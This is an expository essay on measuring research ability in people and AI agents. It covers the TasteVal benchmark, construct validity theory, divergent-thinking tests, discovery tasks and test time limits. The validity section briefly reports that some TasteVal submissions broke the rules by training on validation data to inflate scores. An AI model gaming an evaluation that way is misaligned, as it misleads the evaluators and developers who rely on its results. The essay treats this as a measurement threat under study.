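# Measuring Open-Ended Research Ability in Humans and AI Agents

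## Research ability as something to be measured

In a timed research test, a person or an AI system works on a research problem with fixed resources and a deadline, and the result is graded. Psychologists have long used such tests to study creativity and scientific problem solving in people, and AI researchers now use them to judge how much research a language model can do on its own. Most of the problems are open-ended tasks, which allow many approaches and have no fixed answer, even when a program can score the result. One example is getting the lowest possible error out of a small model in forty hours.

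In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran a test of this sort on eight AI research problems, ranging from curating training data to modelling human preferences. A Researcher, either a human expert or the AI model under test, described experiments in words to a Coder, which was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The Coder wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 (a graphics processor common in AI work) and reported back, and the Researcher then proposed the next experiment. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first. Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each problem as the expert baseline for every model.

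The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better than that baseline. Its compute multiplier was 2.3, meaning the expert baseline needed 2.3 times as much experimental computing to reach the same score. Its average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

The 2.3 has several possible explanations. The model may be better than the experts at deciding which experiment to run next. It may remember more published methods, or write instructions that happen to suit a Coder from the same developer. The experts may have found it awkward to work through a Coder. The model would probably keep its lead on other research under only some of these explanations.

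Most of the terms for sorting such explanations come from psychology. A construct is the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure, as distinct from the score. In the TasteVal case, the construct is skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, and the score is a ratio of processor hours. A criterion is an outcome outside the test, such as later publications, that scores should predict. In AI evaluation, an agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor and a web browser. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, so a score always applies to a model in a particular scaffold.

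Reliability is the consistency of scores across repeated attempts, tasks or judges. Classical test theory treats an observed score X as a stable part T plus random error E, and defines reliability as Var(T)/Var(X), the share of the variation in scores that does not come from error. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each problem and put a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37 around the estimated ratio of 2.3. That interval runs from a 15 percent lead over the experts to a lead of more than four to one.

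### The parts of research

Research taste is skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but not in carrying experiments out. Jaffe and Sherburn make the same distinction when they divide AI research into taste and implementation. A finer division into five parts makes it easier to see what any one test covers.

| Part of research | What it involves | In TasteVal |
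|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Deciding which problem deserves the time | The testers choose; the score leaves it out |
| Designing experiments | Deciding what to try next | The Researcher does it, and the score depends on it |
| Carrying experiments out | Writing code, debugging, running it | The Coder does it for models and experts alike |
| Interpreting results | Deciding what a result means for the next step | The Researcher does it, and it affects the score indirectly |
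| Judging when a finding is good enough | Deciding whether to stop, check further or start again | A scoring program does most of it; the Researcher can mark one submission as final |

Other work focuses on taste, which *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) defines as the ability to judge which untested ideas deserve pursuit. Journal editors and funders exercise this judgement daily. Eleven leading models barely beat chance when they sorted management research pitches by quality. Researchers at Anthropic tested a similar judgement with TASTE, a benchmark built from pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher.

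Models do worse than people at judging proposals, but at least one does better than people at designing experiments. The studies are only loosely comparable, since they used different models and fields, and TASTE measures agreement with human opinion while TasteVal measures how well the experiments turned out. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that an agent strong in one part of research is strong in the others.

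### What makes a test valid

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, considered an employer who gives workers a test with blocks. The test serves the employer's purpose if its scores predict job performance, which is the criterion. A tester who says that scores reflect anxiety or "ability to plan experiments" (one of their examples) claims more, because no single outcome fully measures anxiety or planning. Such claims need construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct, such as anxiety or planning ability.

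For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of strict or statistical laws that connect it with other constructs and with things people can observe. To validate a test, researchers derive predictions from the network and check them. If TasteVal scores reflect skill at designing experiments, experienced researchers should score higher than beginners. Practice that raises the score should also make someone better at research outside the test, and if only the score improves, that counts against the test. The transcripts should show that low scorers chose poor experiments rather than, say, misreading the instructions. Cronbach and Meehl also warned that people who attach different networks to the same word will not accept each other's evidence. A high TasteVal score could therefore convince Jaffe and Sherburn that a model has taste without convincing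 Gong and colleagues.

They wanted validity stated as a degree, and gave a numerical example. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, the creative share has a tentative lower bound of 36% and lies between 36% and 84%. This arithmetic is harder to apply to AI models because newer models tend to be better at most things, so two tests can correlate strongly across models without measuring the same ability.

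People can also come to trust an instrument over the criterion they first used to check it. This happened with thermometers, which were first judged by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, and with Binet's intelligence test, which first won acceptance because it agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils. People could one day trust a benchmark over expert opinion of research proposals in the same way, though the benchmark would first have to show a regularity that expert opinion lacks.

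*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) argues that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. The score of 2.3 could therefore be good evidence about designing machine-learning experiments but poor evidence about research ability in general. Messick named two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores caused by something other than the construct, such as typing speed.

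Keeping an irrelevant skill from affecting a test's scores can make the test too narrow to measure a broader ability. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn gave all the programming to the Coder so that coding skill would not affect the score for taste. That score is incomplete as a measure of research ability, because programming is part of doing AI research. Messick recognized that such cases were contentious. For example, skill at explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers wanted to assess.

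Irrelevant factors can lower or raise a score. An expert who normally thinks while coding may do worse when every idea has to go through an intermediary, which would be construct-irrelevant difficulty. A Researcher who has the Coder train on the validation data, which is reserved for checking progress, benefits from construct-irrelevant easiness. Every TasteVal task forbids this, and a third of the submissions that broke the rules did it. An audit found no violations in the official submissions of the current leading models, so this kind of cheating probably does not explain the 2.3.

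Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, made this way of thinking easier to apply. From 1992, he asked testers to write out their interpretation as a chain of inferences. The chain runs from a performance to a score, from the score to expected performance on similar tasks, from there to performance outside the test, and finally to a decision. If any link fails, so does the interpretation. Kane's approach would require Jaffe and Sherburn to support each step. Repeated runs and a scoring program support the early steps, but the step from eight problems with quick feedback to research inside an AI company needs evidence beyond the test itself.

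Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, criticized the direction of validity theory and argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. In their view, validation should study how the attribute produces the score, rather than correlations with other attributes. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argued that no test can be valid in this sense unless some version of scientific realism is true. Scientific realism is roughly the view that the unobservable things in good theories exist.

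Borsboom and colleagues would ask whether "experimental taste" is a real attribute of a person or a model, and whether having more of it saved the processor hours. Jaffe and Sherburn can compute their number without answering these questions because they define taste through compute, so a Researcher who matches the expert's score with half the computing has twice the taste. The definition leaves open whether an expert and a language model with equal scores share any attribute. Cronbach and Meehl's account has the same gap in a milder form, since they wrote about attributes of people, and a network of laws that holds for people may not hold for models.

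In practice the two sides differ less than they seem to. Cronbach and Meehl considered watching people work one of the best informal ways to learn what a test measures, and Messick thought that direct study of the processes behind responses might be the most illuminating evidence. Such study is easier with agents, because their transcripts record each step. But a causal account has to cover both what an agent did and why, and a transcript is better evidence of what it did.

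### Validity in AI evaluation

AI researchers usually measure ability with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well benchmarks for language models meet the standards of construct validity. They narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences up to 2024 down to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then recorded the phenomenon (the paper's term for the construct), task, metric and claim for each one. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

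Most of the articles, 78.2%, defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, 32.4% included a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The articles often chose tasks for convenience. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show how well a model handles harder numbers.

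The percentages are approximate. Each article had one main reviewer. A second reviewer repeated the work on 46 of them, and agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it ended before most of the current tests of research agents appeared.

Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations:

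- define the phenomenon and say what the benchmark excludes;
- keep unrelated skills from affecting the score;
- choose tasks that represent the whole range;
- admit the limits of reused data;
- guard against contamination, which occurs when a model has met the test material in training;
- compare models statistically;
- analyse their errors;
- justify the claim that the benchmark measures the phenomenon.

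TasteVal does well on several of these. It defines taste, states that it excludes the choice of problems, reports uncertainty intervals and keeps its tasks private. However, its eight tasks are a small sample of AI research.

Agents add further measurement problems because they work in simulated environments and produce results that are hard to check. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) call for task validity, meaning that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity, meaning that a pass indicates success. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. In one simulation of airline customer service, some requests were impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring counted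 an empty response to such requests as a success. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks and outscored an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

When people or models do the grading, reliability is also a problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban picked the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the field. Agreement would not be enough anyway, because graders can agree perfectly about a performance that the test itself has distorted.

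### Why developers and governments want the measurement

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all list automated AI research in their safety frameworks as a capability to track. They are concerned that AI systems able to improve AI could speed up the development of more capable successors, perhaps faster than anyone can prepare for. Research taste matters here because computing power is limited. *TastyBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong about measuring taste in language models, argues that a model that picks the right experiments learns more from the same hardware, so better taste has a similar effect to more computing power.

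Forecasters want a numerical measure of research ability for the same reason. When Jaffe and Sherburn substituted their estimate into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of AI progress, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive. It assumes that the recent trend will continue and that TasteVal has construct validity, meaning that its scores reflect taste in frontier AI research.

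Governments have less evidence to work with. The taxonomy of model capabilities that accompanies the European Union's AI Act includes autonomous AI development because it plays a part in scenarios where people lose control of AI systems. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 questions from public benchmarks with this taxonomy and found none that covered autonomous AI development. TasteVal would not change that count because Jaffe and Sherburn do not release its tasks.

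## What human tests of creativity and scientific problem solving measure

Psychologists have been trying to measure open-ended thinking since 1950, when J. P. Guilford called for more research on creativity in a presidential address to the American Psychological Association. Guilford thought intelligence tests missed creative ways of solving problems. He distinguished divergent thinking, which produces many answers to one prompt, from convergent thinking, which narrows the possibilities to the best one. The most widely used creativity tests still measure divergent thinking, and psychologists have spent decades comparing the scores with intelligence, creative work and later achievements.

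### Divergent thinking and the fluency problem

In the Alternative Uses Task, people have a few minutes to list unusual uses for a common object. *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (2026), for example, used a fork and a bottle, with a three-minute limit. Fluency is the number of usable answers, flexibility is the number of categories they fall into, and originality is how uncommon they are. A simple way to score originality is to give a point for each answer that few other people thought of. Here are two invented answer sheets for a brick.

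| Use for a brick | Category | Rare? | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a wall | Construction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pave a path | Construction | No | | Yes |
| Prop a door open | Weight | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hold down papers | Weight | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hold down a tarpaulin | Weight | No | | Yes |
| Break a window | Tool | No | | Yes |
| Grind it into red pigment | Raw material | Yes | Yes | Yes |
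| Heat it to warm a bed | Heat store | Yes | | Yes |

Ana scores 4 for fluency, 3 for flexibility and 1 for originality. Ben scores 8, 5 and 2. A quarter of each person's answers are rare, but Ben's originality score is twice Ana's because he gave twice as many answers. If every answer has the same chance p of being rare, someone who gives n answers can expect an originality total of n × p. The expected total therefore grows with the number of answers even when the ideas get no better.

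People may produce a long list because they are inventive, patient or willing to write down anything. Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, add that typing speed can affect the length of the list, since slow typists can lose ideas when time is short. Rarity has the further weakness of depending on sample size. An answer that only one person gives in a class of 30 may appear many times among 3,000 people.

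The fluency problem also affects the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, the most widely used battery. Its verbal form includes an unusual-uses task, and in its figural form people complete and title drawings. Scorers first count the valid responses, then count how many are unusual and how many categories the responses cover.

Researchers have proposed several corrections, and each has a drawback. Warne, Golightly and Black (2022), in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, divided the other scores by the number of valid answers. Ana and Ben would then tie at 0.25 for originality. But a person who wrote only "grind it into red pigment" would get a perfect 1.0. A person with no valid answers would have no score, so Warne and colleagues had to drop five participants.

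Judges can instead rate each answer for creativity, and researchers can average the ratings. Averaging removes the reward for giving more answers, but a brilliant idea then counts for less if the same person also gave ten ordinary ones. Some researchers ask people to pick a set number of their best answers, and only those are rated. Everyone then has the same number of rated answers, but the score also depends on how well people recognise their good ideas. Researchers can also fix the number of answers in advance. In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026), 66 language models each gave exactly ten uses for a brick. The 240 people in the comparison had no quota and gave 1,739 uses, about seven each.

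### Whether the tests measure something other than intelligence

Divergent thinking scores are only weakly related to intelligence, so they can add information that intelligence tests don't provide. Gerwig and colleagues pooled 849 correlations from 112 studies with 34,610 participants and found an average correlation of 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.30), which means the two measures share about 6% of their variation. The estimate corrects for unreliable tests and excludes 444 correlations that the fluency problem could have distorted.

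The correlation depended on how researchers gave and scored the task. It was 0.20 for fluency scores, but 0.31 to 0.37 for originality scores when people took the task under test conditions and were told to be creative. When researchers presented the task as a game, the correlation was not statistically significant. The same task can therefore measure somewhat different abilities, depending on what people think it requires.

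Divergent thinking is more closely linked to memory. Miroshnik, Forthmann and colleagues (2023) combined 47 studies and found that it had a correlation of 0.47 with retrieval ability, or how readily people recall information, and 0.31 with processing speed. When people list uses for an object under a time limit, much of what looks like invention may be quick recall.

A creativity test may correlate weakly with an intelligence test because the two measure different abilities, or because one of them does not measure any single ability well. Warne and colleagues tried to find out which in a registered report, a study whose plan reviewers approve before the results are in. They gave 427 people, mostly students, both forms of the Torrance tests and a short intelligence test, the ICAR. They analyzed the thirteen resulting subscores with confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify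 which unobserved abilities, or factors, produce which scores and check how well that model reproduces the correlations in the data.

They compared nine models. The table gives two measures of fit. CFI should be at least 0.90, and SRMR should be no more than 0.08. SRMR is roughly the average gap between the correlations the model predicts and the observed correlations.

| Model | Factors behind the thirteen scores | CFI | SRMR |
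|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | One for each of the three tests | 0.81 | 0.096 |
| 1b | As 1a, with a general factor above them | 0.81 | 0.096 |
| 2a | Divergent thinking and intelligence | 0.57 | 0.107 |
| 2b | As 2a, with a general factor above them | No solution | No solution |
| 3a | Verbal and non-verbal ability | 0.59 | 0.132 |
| 3b | As 3a, with a general factor above them | No solution | No solution |
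| 4a | As 1a, but with the figural test split into "innovative" and "adaptive" factors | 0.83 | 0.090 |
| 4b | As 4a, with a general factor above them | No solution | No solution |
| 5 | One general factor for everything | 0.22 | 0.149 |

No model met the standard Warne and colleagues had set in advance. The models that came closest treated the three tests as separate, but even these gave impossible or undefined values for some quantities. The model with a single general factor did worst, which is some evidence against the idea that all the scores reflect intelligence.

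An unplanned follow-up suggested that the problem was with the figural Torrance test. The intelligence test fitted a one-factor model almost perfectly, but the figural test did not. Warne and colleagues concluded that the figural test probably does not measure any one thing, and they recommended against using its overall score outside research.

That conclusion depends partly on how Warne and colleagues corrected for fluency. In the verbal test, fluency and adjusted flexibility correlated at -0.71, which they interpret as a sign that people who produce many answers sacrifice variety. Arithmetic alone could produce much of that correlation, because people run out of new categories as their lists get longer, so the number of categories per answer falls. Warne and colleagues acknowledge that their correction turned many positive correlations negative. Earlier studies using raw scores had found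 acceptable models of the figural test, and Yoojoong Kim, using data from 379 American elementary school pupils, settled on a version of the innovative and adaptive split. Either those models fit because fluency raises all the raw scores together, as Warne and colleagues suspect, or the correction removed some real structure. Warne and colleagues' data are open, so other researchers can try other corrections.

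### Predicting creative achievement

The best-known evidence that divergent thinking matters outside the test comes from a fifty-year follow-up of pupils whom E. Paul Torrance tested at three Minneapolis schools in the late 1950s. The main Torrance scores correlated between 0.20 and 0.29 with later personal achievements, roughly those without public recognition, while IQ had a slight negative correlation with later achievement. The Torrance scores did not significantly predict public achievement, which is closer to achievement in a research career. Public achievement was instead associated with a combination of intelligence and creativity.

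A much larger estimate comes from Jonathan Plucker, who reanalysed an earlier round of the follow-up in 1999. In Plucker's model, divergent thinking explained just under half of the variation in adult creative achievement, more than three times the contribution of IQ. Such models estimate the correlation between two abilities after removing measurement error. The simplest version of the correction is

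r(corrected) = r(observed) / √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion).

If both measures have a reliability of 0.78, correcting for measurement error raises an observed correlation of 0.29 to 0.37, which corresponds to 14% of the variation. Ordinary measurement error therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between the fifty-year correlations and Plucker's result. The two analyses also used different outcomes and statistical models, and the choice of outcome may matter most.

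Baer (2011), in *How Divergent Thinking Tests Mislead Us*, objected to the outcomes used. Torrance's former pupils reported their own achievements, often by making lists. People who readily write long lists for an examiner would do well on the test and would also appear to have achieved more, even if they had created nothing of note. Plucker's results partly support this, because verbal but not figural divergent thinking predicted achievement. Plucker suggested that the achievement checklists might favour people with linguistic talent.

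Other studies mostly find small correlations between test scores and creative achievement. In a 2008 meta-analysis, Kyung Hee Kim found average correlations of about 0.22 for divergent thinking and 0.17 for IQ. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) updated the IQ figure to 0.16, based on 30 studies, and found stronger correlations for achievement in science than in the arts. Divergent thinking tests therefore predict creative achievement at most slightly better than intelligence tests do.

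Better scoring might improve the prediction. In *Do dimensional psychopathology measures relate to creative achievement or divergent thinking?*, scores calculated using the test manual correlated 0.15 with creative achievement (not significant), while judges' overall ratings of creativity correlated 0.32. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so this one sample cannot show that the judges' ratings were better. Any short test may still predict little because, as Karwowski and colleagues point out, an intelligence test takes minutes and a creative achievement takes years or decades.

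### General creativity or creativity in a domain

A person who thinks of clever uses for a brick may not think of clever experiments. Baer once worked as a creativity trainer and assumed that creativity was general, so that students could apply the same techniques to anything. In *The Trouble with "Creativity"*, Baer describes trying to prove this and finding that the evidence contradicted it. Baer now compares creativity to expertise, which people can have in several fields but not in general.

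The evidence for this view includes Torrance's own finding that the verbal and figural tests correlated at only 0.06. Baer compared eighth-grade pupils' scores on an unusual-uses item with experts' ratings of poems, stories, word problems and equations that the pupils made up. Three of the four correlations were smaller than 0.20 in absolute value, and the other was 0.34. In Han's study of 109 people, six divergent thinking scores did not predict creative performance in any of three domains. Ratings of the same people's work in different domains also correlate weakly, and Baer reports that most of this correlation tends to disappear after controlling for IQ.

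Different creativity tests may measure largely different abilities. In *Gender Differences in the Distribution of Creativity Scores*, 16 of 18 correlations between divergent thinking and creative problem solving were not significant, and the other two were below 0.2.

People who believe in a general component can answer much of this. Baer's study had only 50 pupils, so a correlation of zero in the sample is compatible with a true correlation of nearly 0.3 in either direction. One poem is also a noisy measure of a person's creativity in poetry, and noise in both domains lowers the observed correlation between them. If intelligence contributes to creative work in every field, removing the effect of IQ may remove part of the general ability. It is also hard to prove that two abilities are unrelated. In *The Aha! Glow*, creativity scores on the uses task correlated only 0.095 with success on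 word puzzles that have one right answer, but a formal test could not establish that the true correlation was close to zero.

Many psychologists think creativity is partly general and partly specific to a domain. Yoshida (2026), in *Development and validation of the creative personality and thinking styles scale*, treats personality, thinking style and motivation as general, and expertise as domain-specific. Scores on Yoshida's questionnaire for the general part correlated 0.75 with people's confidence in their own creativity but only 0.18 with a test of divergent thinking, so it may measure self-image more than ability. Twin research supports the mixed view better. *Creative achievement* describes a study by de Manzano and Ullén in which intelligence, openness to experience and creative achievement overlapped modestly, while artistic and scientific achievement each had substantial genetic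 influences of their own.

Most of these results are consistent with a modest general component and a large specific one. A test of research ability should therefore use research problems, preferably from the field in question.

### Tests built from scientific work

Frederiksen and Ward (1978), in *Measures for the Study of Creativity in Scientific Problem-Solving*, thought that divergent thinking tests were too simple to stand in for scientific work. Studying eminent scientists directly had the opposite problem, because their circumstances differ too much for a fair comparison. Frederiksen and Ward therefore took pieces of a researcher's job and turned them into standard exercises for psychology students:

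- Formulating Hypotheses: read a study's main result and write explanations for it.
- Evaluating Proposals: criticise research proposals supposedly written by students.
- Solving Methodological Problems: suggest ways around an obstacle in planning a study.
- Measuring Constructs: devise ways to observe something such as bigotry or leadership without ratings or self-reports.

In a sample item for the first test, a table shows the IQs of 822 children by birth weight. The average rises from 84.8 for the lightest babies to 95.9 for the heaviest. The student writes possible explanations and marks the best one. A student might write that poverty lowers both birth weight and IQ, or that some very light babies suffered brain damage at birth.

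Scorers sorted the answers into categories that four judges had already ranked for quality. Each problem gave up to six scores: the average quality of the answers, the quality of the best one, the quality of the one the student preferred, the number of answers, the number of unusual ones, and the number that were both unusual and good. An answer generally counted as unusual if it made up no more than 5% of all answers. Separating these scores makes the fluency problem easier to see but does not remove it, because a student who writes more hypotheses has more chances to write a very good one.

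Frederiksen and Ward tried the tests on 3,586 applicants to graduate school during a sitting of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the American admissions test. Each applicant had 25 minutes to do two or three problems, and the researchers combined the results to estimate how full six-problem tests of about 45 minutes would perform. The table gives low and high reliability estimates for three of the scores.

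| Test | Average quality | Number of answers | Unusual and good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulating Hypotheses | 0.62–0.71 | 0.67–0.78 | 0.46–0.59 |
| Evaluating Proposals | 0.61–0.79 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.44–0.58 |
| Solving Methodological Problems | 0.46–0.62 | 0.61–0.73 | 0.05–0.21 |
| Measuring Constructs | 0.77–0.88 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.17–0.34 |

The number of answers that are both unusual and good comes closest to what most people mean by scientific creativity, but it is the least reliable score on every test. Such answers are rare, so a student's score depends heavily on luck. Counting all answers is more reliable but measures their quality less well.

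The scores correlated weakly with the GRE, especially the scores that counted answers. Frederiksen and Ward then surveyed the students about their first year of graduate school. Students who had written more answers, more that were unusual, or more that were both unusual and good tended to rate their professional skills higher and to report more research collaboration, more published papers and more work designing and maintaining apparatus. The GRE predicted these accomplishments less well but predicted grades and the quality of the students' departments better.

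The number of ideas was therefore useful here, though it was a nuisance in the brick task. Thinking of five plausible explanations for a finding may require knowledge of psychology, while thinking of five uses for a brick requires very little knowledge. But Baer's objection to Torrance's follow-ups also applies, because the students reported their own accomplishments and people who write a lot on a test may also write a lot on a questionnaire. The first year of graduate study is also very early to judge them as scientists.

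### Watching people make a discovery

Frederiksen and Ward's students never found out whether their hypotheses were right. David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, devised a task in which people could run experiments and learn from the results. Dunbar and Klahr (1988), in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, used a toy robot tank called BigTrak that moves, turns and fires according to a short program typed on its keypad. People first learned the basic commands, then had to find out what one more key, labelled RPT, did in a program.

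The correct answer is that RPT n repeats the last n instructions once. Many people start with the more natural idea that n is the number of repetitions. Adjusting that idea won't solve the task, so they have to think about n in a different way.

Klahr and Dunbar described discovery as a search in two spaces, one of possible hypotheses and one of possible experiments. Results can suggest new hypotheses, which can suggest what to try next. Some adults, whom they called Theorists, thought of the right rule before they had enough evidence to infer it. Others, the Experimenters, ran experiments without a hypothesis in mind and generalised from what they saw. In a second study, ten adults listed every hypothesis they could think of before running any experiments. Those who missed the right rule at that stage could discover it only by generalising from their experiments.

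Nineteen of the 20 adults in the first study found the rule, but only two of the 22 children, aged about 8 to 11, did. Fourteen of the children were certain they had succeeded. The children started with different hypotheses, stuck with their first way of seeing the problem and did not check new ideas against earlier results. The last two failings would be just as serious in professional research, and a test that scored only the final answer would not reveal them.

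BigTrak is much weaker as a measure of individual ability. Almost every adult succeeds, so passing is little evidence of which adult is the better researcher. The task also has only one rule to find, and anyone who has found it cannot take the test again. It is more useful for comparing groups. In later experiments with more realistic material, psychologists showed many general skills in experimental design and interpretation that bright undergraduates lacked. This counts against the strongest form of domain specificity, in which nothing carries over from one problem to another.

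BigTrak leaves out a good deal of scientific discovery. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) added two more spaces, one of ways to represent data and one of experimental paradigms, or general types of experiment. Working scientists often have to invent these representations and paradigms, but BigTrak supplies both, since everyone watches the same tank and runs the same kind of program.

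### Simulated worlds and short systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues used much more realistic tests, in which people ran computer-simulated worlds that kept changing. In the best known, 48 people each acted as mayor of a fictional town called Lohhausen for ten simulated years. The model had about 2,000 variables, including taxes, housing and the finances of the town's factory. The mayors were not given a list of which variables affected which, and their only goal was the vague one of making the town prosper. They had to decide for themselves what to find out and what prosperity meant.

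The successful mayors asked more often why things happened and tested their assumptions. The mayors' performance had almost no correlation with their intelligence test scores. Dörner took this as evidence that managing a complex situation requires abilities that intelligence tests don't measure.

Unreliable measurement could also explain a near-zero correlation between intelligence and performance in the simulation. Each person ran the town once, and an early mistake could ruin the following years, so the town's final state may have been a poor measure of skill. If the true correlation were 0.50, and the reliabilities were 0.80 for the intelligence test and 0.25 for one run of the simulation, the expected observed correlation would be 0.50 × √(0.80 × 0.25), or about 0.22. A sample of 48 could then easily produce a correlation near zero. Vague goals made the problem worse, because a mayor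 who cared most about jobs and another who cared most about the budget would make different decisions even if they were equally able.

Experiments with a smaller simulation, the Tailorshop, supported this explanation. People run a shirt factory for twelve simulated months and try to increase its value. Wiebke Putz-Osterloh at first found no correlation between performance and intelligence here either, but one appeared when people had a diagram of how the variables were connected.

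Richer simulations can still measure something useful. In *Beyond IQ*, Danner and colleagues (2011) gave 173 employees two simulated decision tasks and two intelligence tests, each on two occasions, to separate lasting differences between people from chance variation in a single run. Performance in the simulations was substantially related to intelligence, but it also helped predict supervisors' ratings beyond what intelligence predicted. Intelligence was the best predictor of income and education.

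Samuel Greiff, Joachim Funke and others solved the problem of single runs in another way. Their test, MicroDYN, replaces one large world with a series of small ones that take about five minutes each. In one, three kinds of handball training affect a team's motivation, throwing power and exhaustion. The labels are mostly arbitrary, so knowing about handball does not help. Simple linear equations control each system, for example

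motivation(next round) = motivation(now) + 2 × training A.

People first explore a system by changing its inputs and watching its outputs. They then draw arrows to show which inputs affect which outputs, and finally try to bring the outputs to target values in a few steps. The best way to explore is to change one input at a time, as in a controlled experiment. Separate scores measure exploration, knowledge and control of the system. Everyone works on many independent systems, so a bad start on one cannot ruin the overall result, and reliabilities are usually above 0.7.

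These short systems may test little beyond reasoning. In a 2015 meta-analysis by Stadler and colleagues, complex problem solving correlated 0.43 on average with intelligence, and the link was strongest for tests made up of several short systems. Wüstenberg, Greiff and Funke (2012), in *Complex Problem Solving: More than Reasoning?*, argued that such tests also measure something else. They gave 222 university students MicroDYN and Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns. MicroDYN scores helped predict school grades even after controlling for Raven scores. But Raven's matrices cover only one part of intelligence, and a broader set of intelligence tests might account for MicroDYN's added predictive value. Doing well in school is also very different from handling the messy situations that interested Dörner.

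In *Complex Problem Solving: What It Is and What It Is Not* (2017), Dörner and Funke argued that systems like those in MicroDYN leave out much of what makes a problem complex, such as unclear goals, conflicting aims and the need to keep going when plans fail. Funke was criticizing an approach he had helped to develop. Defenders of short systems can reply that a realistic task is little use for comparing people if the same person gets a very different score the next day. Both arguments are good, but they concern different uses. A long simulation can show how people deal with complexity, while a set of short systems is better for ranking them.

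### What realism costs

A formula from classical test theory makes the trade-off between reliability and coverage more precise. If one problem has reliability r, a test of k similar problems has reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Frederiksen and Ward's low estimate of reliability for the number of hypotheses was 0.67 with six problems, which implies about 0.25 for a single problem. Reaching 0.90, a common standard for decisions about individuals, would take 27 problems, or nearly three and a half hours at seven and a half minutes each. The more meaningful score, which counts only hypotheses that were both unusual and good, would need 64 problems and eight hours to reach the same reliability.

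Longer and more realistic problems take up even more testing time. TasteVal has eight problems and limits processor time to forty hours on each. At forty hours each, 27 problems would take 1,080 hours for every person or model. A forty-hour problem involves many more decisions than a seven-minute one, so each problem is probably a more reliable measure, and fewer may be enough. But someone who happens to know the problem's subject well has an advantage in every one of those decisions.

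## What a time limit does to a research test

A time limit affects both how much people achieve and which abilities a test measures. Someone with two minutes to list uses for a brick writes down whatever comes to mind. Someone with twenty minutes has time to run out of easy answers, and the score then depends more on patience and willingness to try something different. In a research test, a short limit likewise favours people who already know the area and settle for a safe first attempt, while a long one leaves time for failed experiments and for preparation that pays off later. In Messick's terms, a short limit can cause construct underrepresentation by cutting out part of the work, and construct-irrelevant variance by rewarding speed that the tester did not mean to measure.

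### Time limits in creativity tests

Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan, who published a well-known set of creativity tests in 1965, recommended giving people as much time as they wanted, in a setting more like a game than an exam. They hoped to keep anxiety about performance from affecting the scores. They also suspected that differences in testing conditions explained why earlier studies disagreed about how creativity relates to intelligence. The psychologist Teresa Amabile later argued that people have creative ideas by combining concepts and judging which combinations are interesting, and that time pressure discourages this exploration.

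*Testing Conditions and Creative Performance* (Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2019) describes two objections to untimed testing. John Hattie thought untimed tests would be difficult to standardise. Guilford worried that people with plenty of time would invent strategies that changed what the task measured. For example, a person could list every property of a brick and think of a use for each, and the score would then partly reflect that method.

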